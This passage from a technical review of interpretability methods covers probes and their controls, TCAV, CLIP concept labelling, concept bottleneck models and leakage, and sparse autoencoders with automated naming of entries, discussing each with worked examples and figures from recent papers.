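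This happens whenever the word vectors are linearly independent, as they generally are when there are fewer pairs than dimensions. Five vectors for each of nine object names make 45 pairs, far fewer than the 768 dimensions. A linear map could fit them exactly even if someone had matched the words to the objects at random. The ridge penalty prevents an exact fit, but with a small λ the error is still close to zero, so a low error on these pairs is not evidence of a real relationship between the word vectors and the objects.

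The most useful check is to hold out whole concepts, for example by training the map without any sentences about cubes and then testing it on them. This shows whether the map has found something that the two spaces share. If the map was trained on other sentences about cubes, success on new ones shows only that it recognises the word "cube".

Negative examples test whether the link can also reject vectors that match none of the known objects. Nirenburg and colleagues converted vectors for "block" in the sense of a city block and "ball" in the sense of a dance, and neither landed near any object. They show this in a plot but give no error rates. A nearest-neighbour search always returns some neighbour, so an agent also needs a maximum distance beyond which it answers "unknown". Krishnaswamy and Ghaffari had built a threshold of this kind to detect new types of object. It always recognised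 capsules as new when the network already knew cylinders, but it recognised cylinders as new at most 75% of the time when the network already knew capsules.

To see how well a method scores without any real connection between vectors and concepts, one can assign the labels at random, fit the map again and repeat the test on held-out items. The score should fall to chance. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard version for probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a concept from a network's vectors. This version gives each word a random label, because a probe can score well by memorising words. Neither 2023 paper reports this check, and their data would allow only a weak one. With four flat-sided types and three round ones, there are only 35 ways to assign the two labels, so a random assignment would be correct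 about 3% of the time.

Untrained networks are another useful control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which standard statistical methods appeared to show a dead fish responding to human emotions. In the paper's example, a simple probe on a version of BERT with random weights could still predict better than chance whether film reviews were positive. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) reports probe accuracies of 0.98 for CLIP and 0.90 for a random network on one set of images. Most of CLIP's accuracy is therefore weak evidence about what it learned. The two networks differed much more on the paper's retrieval test, where CLIP scored 0.93 and the random network scored 0.25.

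*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) includes most of these checks and gives good support for linear bridges in general. It compares the directions inside each model that most increase the model's tendency to output a given word. Across 23 language models, these directions had similar arrangements in the late layers, with an average score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match. Shuffling the words reduced the score to 0.002. Murphy and Brostow then used 1,446 words to fit a rotation that converts directions from a model trained only on text into directions in a model that also processes images. They subtracted the "dog" direction from the "elephant" direction in the text model, converted the result, and added it to the second model's vectors for a photograph of a dog. This changed the second model's answer to "elephant", although neither word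 had been used to fit the rotation.

Each of the text model's vectors has 4,096 numbers, far more than the 1,446 words used for fitting, so a close fit on those words would also have proved nothing. The evidence comes from the held-out words. But 1,446 pairs is about 32 times the 45 available for the stacking objects, and the photograph test covered only 12 classes. Linear maps can clearly work between networks that learned separately, but we don't yet know whether a LEIA could build a reliable one from a few dozen examples.

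### Concept activation vectors

In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues proposed another way to link vectors to concepts using labelled examples, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) explains how it works. To find a direction for "stripes", researchers collect striped images and random images, compute their vectors at some layer of the network, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped images.

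The method then measures whether moving in that direction would make a prediction such as "zebra" more likely. For an image x, the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v,

where h(x) is the layer's vector for the image, g computes the zebra score from that vector, and ∇g is the gradient of that score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. If that holds for 80 of 100 zebras, the score is 0.8, while a score near 0.5 means that stripes have no consistent effect.

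TCAV works on an already trained network and needs few labels. A typical concept in one widely used collection has about 50 examples. TCAV also measures how a concept affects the output, which a word-to-object map doesn't. But the result depends on which random images are drawn. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that the same network and concept can score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

They prove that the variance of the vector v falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images, but the variance of the TCAV score often levels off. The score counts only the sign of S(x), so an image with sensitivity near zero can switch from counting fully to not counting at all. They recommend averaging the score over many runs with a modest number of images each. To estimate the direction itself, they recommend using as many random images as possible and subtracting the average random vector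 from the average concept vector.

Averaging doesn't fix every problem. Wenkmann and Garreau list earlier findings that the direction for a concept can change with the layer, the set of example images and the concept's position in the image, and that it can mix in related concepts. More worryingly, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, found that concept activation vectors and ordinary probes can both give appreciable importance to a concept the classifier couldn't have learned to rely on. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a certain microscope artifact, then added the artifact to the audit images, mostly to those showing melanoma. Both methods treated the artifact as important, and with probes, its importance rose as it became a better predictor of melanoma in the audit images. An auditor could therefore wrongly conclude that the classifier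 relies on the artifact, when the artifact's link to melanoma exists only in the audit images.

### Links through image–text embeddings

CLIP can link vectors to concepts without any new labelled examples, because it can already compare a photograph with the words "a thermostat" by cosine similarity. Adding a concept only requires typing its name, so this is by far the easiest way to fill a large opticon. However, the labels come from the millions of captions in CLIP's training data, and captions often leave things out.

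A high score may therefore reflect what usually appears in similar pictures. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared photographs of the same kind of bird with and without a certain body part visible. CLIP's average score for that part was 15.58 when it was visible and 15.61 when it wasn't. For a different kind of bird without the part, the average was 12.73. The scores thus distinguished the kind of bird but not whether the part was visible. In half of the comparisons, the images without the part visible scored higher, as expected by chance. On a ship, a link like this might indicate that a missing thermostat is present because the photograph shows the housing where it belongs.

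Vision-language models label concepts much more accurately on some datasets than on others, so good results on one dataset can be a poor guide to another. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares labels from several of these models with expert labels. On bird features, over 90% of the best model's labels were correct (precision), and it found over 90% of the features (recall). On a dataset of simple 3D shapes, the best model, CLIP, barely exceeded 30% on either measure.

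CLIP also has trouble with which property belongs to which object. Uselis and colleagues show that its vector for a scene is roughly the sum of vectors for the objects in it, and that each of those is roughly a sum of vectors for properties:

f(scene) ≈ u(red) + u(cube) + u(blue) + u(sphere).

This is only approximate. If it were exact, a red cube beside a blue sphere would get the same vector as a blue cube beside a red sphere, but probes trained on the image vectors alone can tell such scenes apart. CLIP's text vectors combine properties differently from its image vectors, so comparing an image with a caption often fails to distinguish the two scenes. In *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026), a similar model called SigLIP chose between two captions, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. It chose the right caption 95.3% of the time when the wrong one named a different object, but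 only 60.0% of the time when the wrong one swapped two objects.

Negation is an even bigger problem. According to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), CLIP gets a negated description right almost exactly when it gets the plain one wrong, as if the "not" were missing. It also has more trouble with "left" and "right" than with "on" and "under". *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes such failures partly to the rarity of negation in captions and partly to the use of a single vector for a whole image or text, and finds them in larger models of this type too.

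The binding problem may be fixable, since small models that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch on enough data matched properties to objects correctly, even in new combinations. For now, a CLIP link is reasonable for proposing that a photograph shows a thermostat, but it is a poor basis for the statement "the valve on the left is not open", which depends on position, negation and matching a property to an object, all of which CLIP handles badly.

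### Readable information and used information

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested whether a network uses the information readable from its vectors. They trained the network to count black shapes on a grid. They used probes to see where the count was readable, and copied vectors from one image's computation into another's to see which ones changed the answer.

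In the final layers, probes could predict the count from the shapes' vectors with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those vectors had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the count was hard to predict, but copying the vector for one shape from a two-shape image into a one-shape image could change the answer from 1 to 2. Someone who used only probes would therefore have picked the wrong layers as the ones where these vectors affect the answer.

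The difference matters for medical networks as well. Rane and colleagues examined a network that estimates age from brain scans. Probes ranked employment status as the most readable concept after age itself, presumably because retired people tend to be older. But after accounting for age and the other concepts, Rane and colleagues found no significant sign that the estimate depended on employment. They also trained a network to detect binge drinking, and it was right 60% of the time. Their method, which counts only what each concept explains beyond stronger ones, suggested that the network relied mainly on the person's sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex didn't predict drinking, accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance, which is much stronger evidence of that reliance than any probe score.

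A more general test is to remove the information a probe has found and check whether the network's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes this method, called amnesic probing. The results showed that how accurately a probe decodes information need not match how much that information matters to the task.

A LEIA's rules use the concept that the opticon returns, so nobody has to prove that "thermostat" affected the advice. It is still unknown which information in the vector led to that name. A cosine similarity depends on the whole vector, including any information about the shelf and the lighting. To test whether the shelf matters, one can photograph the same part on a different shelf, and then the original shelf without the part. If the empty shelf still scores high for "thermostat", the link depends on the shelf.

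If a robot turns vectors directly into movements, a probe might identify thermostats from those vectors with 99% accuracy, but this wouldn't show that the robot reached for a part because it was a thermostat. To test that, someone would have to change the thermostat information inside the network and see whether the arm still went to the same place.

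## Forcing predictions through named concepts

Concept bottleneck models are meant to guarantee that named concepts determine the answer, so that nobody has to test whether they do afterwards. The network first predicts whether each concept on a fixed list is present, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the current form in 2020, and researchers have argued ever since about whether the answer depends only on the concepts.

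### From vector to concepts to answer

Suppose a network has to name a bird's species. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, describes the usual steps. An encoder turns the photograph into a vector h. For each concept j, such as "black wings", the model computes

p_j = σ(w_j · h + b_j),

where w_j is a direction in the vector space, b_j is a constant and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The result is the predicted probability that the bird has black wings. The second part of the model, called the head, then gives each species y a score,

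s_y = a_y + W_y1 p_1 + W_y2 p_2 + ...,

and the species with the highest score is the answer. Each p_j comes from a linear probe, but here the head receives nothing except the probes' outputs, so anyone can list how much each concept added to the score. In one of Park's examples, the strongest evidence for a rose-breasted grosbeak was that its belly and breast did not have a solid pattern.

People can also correct the concept values, which researchers call an intervention. If the model gives "black wings" a value of 0.9 but the wings in the photograph are brown, a person can set the value to 0, and the head recomputes the scores without any retraining.

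Correcting the concepts a concept bottleneck model predicts can make it more accurate than an ordinary network. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) uses drawings of fictional robots whose type depends on seven body-part concepts. An ordinary network identified the type 88% of the time. A concept bottleneck model was 84.5% accurate by itself, but correcting at most one concept per robot raised this to 91.8%.

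Those corrections were always right. A simulated expert who was right about 80% of the time on every concept achieved 42% of the possible gain, while a language model with about the same average accuracy achieved 11%. The language model's errors were mostly about whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. So the average accuracy of the person or program making the corrections isn't enough to predict how useful the corrections will be.

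In the basic model, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged, even though a bird with a black crown usually has a black throat. Park's model learns typical combinations of concepts and updates the other concepts after each correction. On CUB, a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, five corrections raised its accuracy to 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for a basic model. Wrong corrections can spread in the same way. When 20% of the corrections were wrong and the model treated them all as correct, its average accuracy over the series of corrections fell from about 99% to 82%. Setting it to assume that error rate raised the average to 94%.

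Bottlenecks seem especially useful where a strict rule connects the concepts to the answer. Skirzyński and colleagues also had models judge whether pictured Sudoku boards were valid, which requires all 27 rows, columns and blocks to be valid. Each model could leave boards to a human but had to be 99% accurate on those it decided. The ordinary network decided 2.6% of the boards and the bottleneck model 79.8%. With blurrier pictures, the bottleneck model's share fell to 58.8%. Each concept was only slightly harder to detect, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half.

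### Three ways to train the two parts

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, set out the options. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict concept labels, the head learns to predict answers from the true labels, and the designers connect the two afterwards. Sequential training also fits the encoder first, but the head then learns from the encoder's predictions. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

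λL_c + L_y,

where L_c measures the errors in the concepts, L_y measures the errors in the answers, and λ sets how much the concepts count. With λ = 0 this is just an ordinary network.

Designers also choose what the head receives. A hard value is 0 or 1, a soft value is a probability such as 0.83, and a logit is the raw score before σ turns it into a probability. Joint training is risky when the head receives soft values or logits, because the encoder can reduce the total error by adjusting a concept's value to help the head with the answer, as long as the value still predicts the concept well enough.

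### How 0.83 can mean "tiger"

Suppose a model has to distinguish horses, tigers and zebras, which are equally common, using the single concept "striped". After joint training, it might produce these made-up values:

| Animal | True label for "striped" | Soft value | Hard value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Tiger | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Zebra | 1 | 0.97 | 1 |

Every soft value is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept predictions are 100% accurate. The head can also get every animal right by answering "horse" below 0.5, "tiger" from 0.5 to 0.9 and "zebra" above 0.9. The true labels don't distinguish tigers from zebras, so a head given only those labels could get at most two in three animals right. A person who reads 0.83 as "probably striped" has misunderstood the model, because the head answers "tiger" for that value.

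This is leakage, which *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines as predicted concept values encoding more than the probability that the concept is present. Leakage makes corrections unpredictable. If someone agrees that the tiger is striped and sets the value to 1, the model's answer changes from "tiger" to "zebra". Models that use logits have no finite value for "certainly present", so designers usually substitute the 95th percentile of the values the model produces. In this example that is 0.97, and the answer is still "zebra".

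Parisini and colleagues produced the same effect in an experiment. Their model had to learn two concepts and answer whether at least one was present. With λ = 0.01, the values for the first concept separated the cases by the answer more than by the concept. They warn that a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies could encode signs of metastasis in its value for "tumour grade". A doctor who corrected the grade would then unknowingly erase that information.

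Hard values prevent the trick in the table because tigers and zebras both get 1. In Park's tests, using hard values lowered accuracy only slightly, from 67.5% to 67.3% on CUB and from 39.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy can fall much further when the concept list leaves out something the answer depends on.

A LEIA is closer to the hard case. Its opticon passes on a name, and people wrote the rules that use it, so no training has tuned those rules to exploit a difference between 0.83 and 0.97. That protection would weaken if designers trained the rules or let them use confidence scores. Hard values don't prevent reasoning shortcuts, in which a model learns wrong meanings for concepts but still gets the right answers in training.

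### Side channels

If the concept list is incomplete, designers can also openly let the head use information that the list leaves out. A hybrid model gives the head extra unnamed numbers. A concept embedding model computes two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them in proportion to the concept's probability. A person who corrects the concept selects one of the two vectors, but both are computed from the image, so either can carry other information about the image.

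*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested an open side channel on pictures of clothing. The concept list had categories such as "tops", which covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, so even perfect concept labels allowed only 60.0% accuracy. The model reached 57.1% without the side channel. With it, the model reached 92.4%, about the same as an ordinary network.

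During training, they switched off the side channel at random so that the model would use the concepts where it could. They also measured the concepts' share of the model's predictive power,

CCI = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_s),

where φ_c is the importance of the concepts and φ_s that of the side channel. They recommend a value above 0.5. That seems a low bar for anyone who wants to read the model's reasons, because a score of 0.6 still leaves 40% of the measured importance with numbers nobody can name. But an open side channel at least allows someone to calculate the share, and to switch the channel off and see which answers change.

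### Measuring leakage

Leakage can be hard to notice because it tends to improve accuracy. Kalampalikis and colleagues measure it as

Λ = max(A_model − A_true, 0),

where A_model is the model's accuracy and A_true is the best possible accuracy from the true concepts. In the animal example, Λ is 33 percentage points. On the clothing pictures, a standard bottleneck model with no side channel scored 91.2%, which is 31 points more than its concepts could support. When the researchers replaced its concept values with the true ones, accuracy fell to about 60%.

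They could prevent this without hard values by letting each concept affect only the answers it was relevant to. Adding this restriction reduced Λ from 30 points to zero. However, Λ can't detect leakage when the true concepts are enough to get every answer right, since no model can beat 100%. That was the case for their bird data, where some corrections still made the standard model worse.

Parisini and colleagues instead use mutual information, I(A; B), which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Concept-task leakage occurs when a predicted concept carries more information about the answer than the concept's true label does. In the animal example, the true label for "striped" gives 0.918 bits about the species and the soft value gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, so about 0.67 bits have leaked. Inter-concept leakage occurs when a predicted concept carries more information about another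 concept than its true label does. If the list also included "lives in herds", you could tell from a soft value of 0.83 for "striped" that the animal doesn't live in herds.

A low leakage score can also mislead when a model's answers don't depend on its concepts, because the concept values then don't need to carry hidden information about the answer. Skirzyński and colleagues tested one such design, an energy-based bottleneck. Until someone corrects a concept, it predicts the answer directly from its encoding of the image, so it could score almost no leakage without using its concepts. When CLIP had supplied the concept labels for training, correcting at most one concept per robot reduced this model's accuracy from 83.8% to 66.2%.

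Park's shuffling test is harder to pass by accident. It applies the random-label check for probes to a whole bottleneck model. A model that relies on its concepts should do no better than chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100, after retraining on shuffled concept labels. Park's own model and the model with hard values both scored 1.0%. A "label-free" model, which learns continuous concept values from CLIP's similarity scores, scored 65.3%, about the same as with the correct labels, so the names of its concepts evidently had no bearing on its accuracy.

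*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* takes the few concepts whose true labels correlate most weakly with the answer, then trains one simple classifier on those labels and another on the model's predicted values for the same concepts. If the second classifier does much better, the predicted values contain information beyond the concepts themselves. In the paper's example, a model that has to predict whether a person is male encodes the name of a basketball team in its value for "young".

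Skirzyński and colleagues ran the easiest check, which anyone with access to a model's concept values can do in an afternoon. They rounded each model's soft values to yes or no, which leaves its answer on every concept unchanged. For models trained on automatically generated concepts, accuracy fell by about as much as when they inserted the true labels. Correcting every uncertain concept with CLIP's labels had reduced a label-free model's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, close to chance. Since rounding did similar damage, the corrections themselves were evidently not the cause.

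### The case against leakage

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the problem lies in the training objective, which rewards a concept's component for predicting the concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. In the worst case, the component could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

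They add the missing penalty. If z_j is the component for concept j, their training loss is, in simplified form,

L_y + βL_c + γ Σ_j (z_j − t_j)²,

where β and γ are weights and, for a yes-or-no concept, t_j is 3 if it is present and −3 if it isn't. In the animal example, this would pull the values for tigers and zebras towards the same number.

The test for leakage left some properties off the concept list and measured how much a model's components reduced the uncertainty about those properties, beyond what the true concepts explain. The table gives the results for CUB and for MPI3D, a set of object images where the task was to name the shape.

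| Model | Unlisted information, MPI3D | Accuracy, MPI3D | Unlisted information, CUB | Accuracy, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Standard bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 43.2% | 100.0% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Strongest penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The standard bottleneck removed little of the unlisted information on MPI3D and none on CUB. It kept some information about an object's vertical position, which was irrelevant to the task. The penalty hardly affected how well the models predicted the concepts; accuracy on CUB fell from 96.3% to 95.8%.

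Almudévar and colleagues argue that the drop from 99.9% to 24.9% shouldn't count against their method, because the higher figure never came from the concepts. The evidence supports them. Another design, which gives the head only yes-or-no concepts, scored 24.2% on the same task, so about 25% is probably the most this list of concepts allows. The example is extreme, though, because the listed properties were weak predictors of shape. On CUB, where the concepts are informative, the strongest penalty lowered the score by about four points and still left most of the unlisted information in place.

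### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is not always bad and that designers should control it instead of removing it. Concept labels are expensive, and nobody can list in advance everything a future task will depend on, so a model restricted to an incomplete list of concepts will be inaccurate.

On this view, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. The part of the representation that corrections do not change must contain everything relevant to the answer that the true concepts lack ("sufficiency"). The information about each concept that matters to the answer must be in the part that a correction changes ("localization"). To encourage both, training adds a loss, L_int, which measures errors in the answers after every concept is set to its true value.

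The main experiment used a version of CUB with only 22 concepts. A hybrid model with 500 extra unnamed numbers reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck. The two predicted the concepts about equally well. Corrections also helped the hybrid model, but without L_int, large hybrid models and some other leaky designs hardly responded to corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga then compared which inputs had the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, about as many as between two models trained from different random starting weights (4.45). Without L_int, the overlap was only 2.01. This is good evidence that the hybrid model's head uses the named concepts in a similar way, but not that they explain most of its answers, since 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The concept list also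 can't show where the hybrid model's advantage of almost 26 points came from.

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. I think this confuses two explanations. A bottleneck with hard values can fully explain why it gave its answer, even a wrong one, but it can't explain why the right answer is right. Someone deciding whether to act on the answer needs the explanation of what the model did.

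### Corrections that do harm

In October 2026, researchers from both camps tested whether benign leakage is harmless. They included Espinosa Zarlenga and Banerji, who had worked with Parisini on the leakage scores. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can satisfy localization exactly, come arbitrarily close to sufficiency, and still get much worse when someone corrects a concept.

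Correcting a concept can make the prediction worse because the head learns to combine the predicted concepts, including their typical mistakes, with the unnamed numbers. A correction changes the concept but not those numbers, which can produce a combination that never occurred in training. In the proof, the harm can be arbitrarily large, but it is measured as squared error on numerical answers, so the result can't be used to estimate how much harm to expect in practice.

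They trained hybrid models on CUB with 80 lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting all 50 slightly reduced the average error. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than it had been before any corrections. This matters because few people would check all 50 concepts.

Verghese and colleagues therefore added a second loss, which penalises any single correction that increases the error:

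L_mono = average of max(0, error after the correction − error before it).

This reduced the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4%, and the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed near 78%. The percentages overstate the problem, because even a tiny increase in loss counts as harm. But each figure is an average over many photographs, so a correction could still make the answer for one bird much worse.

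Harm was also more common when the concept list left out more of what the answer depended on, which is when Espinosa Zarlenga recommends leakage. Leakage may be acceptable in a model that only has to be accurate. If people will be correcting the model, its designers should test it after one, two and three corrections, in the order people are likely to make them. Testing only the uncorrected and fully corrected models would have missed most of the harm that Verghese and colleagues found.

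## Finding features first and naming them afterwards

A concept bottleneck model needs its list of concepts before training starts. A sparse autoencoder splits a network's vectors into thousands of learned features without such a list, and people then try to work out what each feature stands for. The method works on a network that already exists, such as the one behind an agent's opticon. But training the autoencoder produces only the features, so every name is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

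### Rewriting a vector

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, set out the usual equations. A vision model divides an image into small patches and computes a vector x for each. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list of activations,

z = σ(W_enc(x − b) + c),

where W_enc is a learned matrix, b and c are constant vectors, and σ sets many of the activations to zero, for instance by replacing every negative number with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from a dictionary of learned directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

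x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ...

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + ...).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activations, which pushes most of them towards zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations. Researchers call the items in the dictionary "features", "latents", "neurons" or "concepts". "Entry" is a safer word, because it leaves open whether an item matches any concept.

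For a toy example, take vectors of three numbers, b = 0 and a dictionary of four entries: d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and d₄ = (0.8, 0, 0.6). A patch has the vector x = (2.00, 0.68, 0.74), and the encoder gives z = (2, 1, 0, 0). The decoder then returns

2d₁ + 1d₂ = (2.00, 0.60, 0.80).

This misses x by (0, 0.08, −0.06), whose squared length is 0.01, or 0.2% of x's squared length. If d₁ turns out to be active on metal housings and d₂ on round dials, a person can read the patch as "metal housing, 2; round dial, 1".

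### How entries get their names

*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method as finding the images that activate an entry most strongly and working out by eye what they have in common. That takes too long for tens of thousands of entries, so researchers also ask language models to propose names, or look for the entry that best matches images people have already annotated.

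The top images can mislead even a careful person. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes entries in DINOv2 called "Elsewhere" concepts. One of the most important entries for recognising a rabbit is active across much of the picture but not on the rabbit. Its heatmap would suggest a name like "grass" or "background". But when the researchers removed the rabbit, the activations around it vanished, so a better name would be "there is a rabbit, but not here".

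A name can also identify the right object but misdescribe what the entry responds to. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) point out in *Beyond Semantics* that an entry named "dog" may respond to the whole animal or only to the texture of fur. If it responds only to fur, a robot that uses it to identify dogs might mistake a rug for one. To tell the two cases apart, Ro et al. crop an image twice, shifting the second crop by one patch, and compare where the entry is active in the area the crops share. Entries that respond to local detail stay on the same patches, while those that depend on the wider scene tend to move.

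Ding and colleagues avoid some of the guesswork by reserving part of the autoencoder for concepts that people choose. They train that part on labels for whether and where each concept appears, and let 36 free entries learn whatever remains. The design resembles a hybrid bottleneck, and somebody still has to name the free entries.

### What the dictionaries contain

Fel and colleagues built a dictionary of 32,000 entries for DINOv2 from 1.4 million images. The dictionary allows eight active entries per vector, and these account for over 88% of the variation in DINOv2's 768 numbers. They then calculated how much each entry contributes to simple classifiers for three tasks. The 50 entries that matter most for separating objects from their surroundings are all active along outlines. To study the entries used for judging depth, they altered images to remove or keep particular cues and found three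 groups, which respond to perspective lines, shadows and changes in fine texture. Hundreds of other entries are active only on registers, which are extra vectors that belong to no particular patch. These entries seem to reflect properties of the whole image, such as lighting or motion blur.

Nobody had trained DINOv2 to recognise outlines, depth or lighting. The names of the depth entries have the best support because the researchers changed the images and measured the response. The names of the register entries come only from looking at examples.

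In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) measured how many known categories such entries recover. They trained autoencoders on DINOv3's vectors for ordinary photographs, then tested them on a different collection in which people had marked every object. For each class, such as "person" or "toilet", they picked the entry that best predicted it. The table counts a class as recovered if that entry's average precision was at least 0.3, where 1 means every patch showing the class ranks above every other patch. The first three methods are older ways of simplifying vectors. A Matryoshka autoencoder learns small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

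| Method | Active entries per patch | Reconstruction error | Classes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | 1 | 50.8% | 2.6% |
| Principal components | 256 | 28.8% | 7.9% |
| Semi-nonnegative factorization | 256 | 29.8% | 7.9% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 379 | 16.6% | 26.4% |
| Matryoshka | 6.5 | 59.1% | 40.5% |
| Matryoshka, k largest kept | 64 | 20.7% | 57.6% |

They repeated the test on fish, using the best design. It recovered seven of ten body parts, such as the head and the dorsal fin, but did worse on parts that took up few patches. In butterflies, they ranked entries by how well each separated two subspecies that look almost identical. A co-author who studies these butterflies judged the top five entries for each of three such pairs, and 60% to 100% of them, depending on the pair, matched traits experts already use.

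The object and body-part labels had no role in training the autoencoders, but Beattie and colleagues used the labels to find the right entry among 16,384. The results therefore show that entries for many known parts exist, but not that someone without the labels would have named them correctly.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of network. The best design recovered only 9.2% of classes from Perception Encoder, a model trained to match images with text, though its reconstruction error there was just 12.0%. Training on human language evidently doesn't guarantee entries that are easier to name.

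### Why a good reconstruction is not enough

The Matryoshka design in the table has more than three times the error of the basic autoencoder but recovers more classes. Beattie and colleagues conclude that reconstruction error and sparsity measure how well a dictionary compresses vectors, not how well its entries match concepts.

In the toy example, if metal housings and round dials always appear together in the training images, the dictionary can replace d₁ and d₂ with one merged entry, (0.89, 0.27, 0.36), with an activation of 2.24. The reconstruction is the same, but it needs one active entry instead of two, and the activations add up to 2.24 instead of 3. The merged entry therefore gives a lower training loss. Someone who named it "dial" would discover the mistake only when the robot saw a housing without a dial.

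In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find the true features, using artificial vectors whose features they knew. Each vector had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 features, some common and some rare. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variation. Three recovered 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, which keeps the k largest activations for each vector, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. When every feature was equally common, the fourth design found 99.9% of them, while the others found almost none. An autoencoder can therefore find the true features, but we can't tell from its reconstruction score whether it has.

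The reconstruction error can also contain important information. In the toy example, suppose x represents a thermostat and (2.00, 0.52, 0.86) represents a pressure switch. Both give z = (2, 1, 0, 0) and the same reconstruction, with an error of 0.2% each, so everything that distinguishes them is in that error. Even if the dictionary had an entry for the difference, its activation would be only 0.1, and a design that keeps only the two largest activations would discard it.

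Work on language models suggests that real residues contain some structure as well as noise. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose autoencoders with ones trained on clinical text. The general ones left behind more structure that a dictionary could in principle have represented, while the specialised ones left a smaller residue that was harder to describe with directions. A ship's operator might therefore do better with a dictionary trained on engine parts than with one trained on everyday photographs. A large residue may also be a sign that an input is unlike the training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that such inputs need more active entries and often leave a larger residue. Checking the size of the residue would not help with the pressure switch, because its residue is exactly as small as the thermostat's.

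### Scoring a name

One way to test a name is to see whether it predicts when the entry will be active. Researchers on language models call the result an autointerpretability score, and Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to images in September 2026. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the vectors of image patches.
2. Divide each image into a grid of 16 squares and have a captioning model describe each square.
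3. Choose one entry, take five images that activate it strongly, and give a language model the captions along with the entry's activation in each square, on a scale from 0 to 10. The model proposes what the entry responds to.
4. Give a language model that explanation and the captions for ten other images, five that activate the entry strongly and five chosen at random. The model predicts the activation in every square.
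5. Calculate the correlation r between the predicted and the true activations. A score of 1 is a perfect linear match, and 0 means no linear relationship.

The language model explained entry 4,762 of one dictionary as green vegetation, especially the textures and shapes of leaves, grass and plants. The predictions based on this explanation had a correlation of 0.76 with the true activations, which is a high score. But one of the squares the explanation was based on showed blue sky and clouds, and the entry's activation there was 6, the same as for a leaf and higher than for a field of grass. A reader would not expect that from the explanation and the score. The correlation also doesn't measure errors of scale. For several squares, the model predicted 9 when the true value was 5.

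Chiaburu and colleagues also gave the same task to 21 people and kept the answers of 16, after removing those whose explanations were missing or too vague. Each participant explained two entries, one for branches and one for water, and then predicted activations on a three-point scale. Across 14 images, the language model's scores and the participants' scores correlated at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This result is encouraging but very imprecise, and because both entries were easy to describe, it provides little evidence about entries for which people have no ready word.

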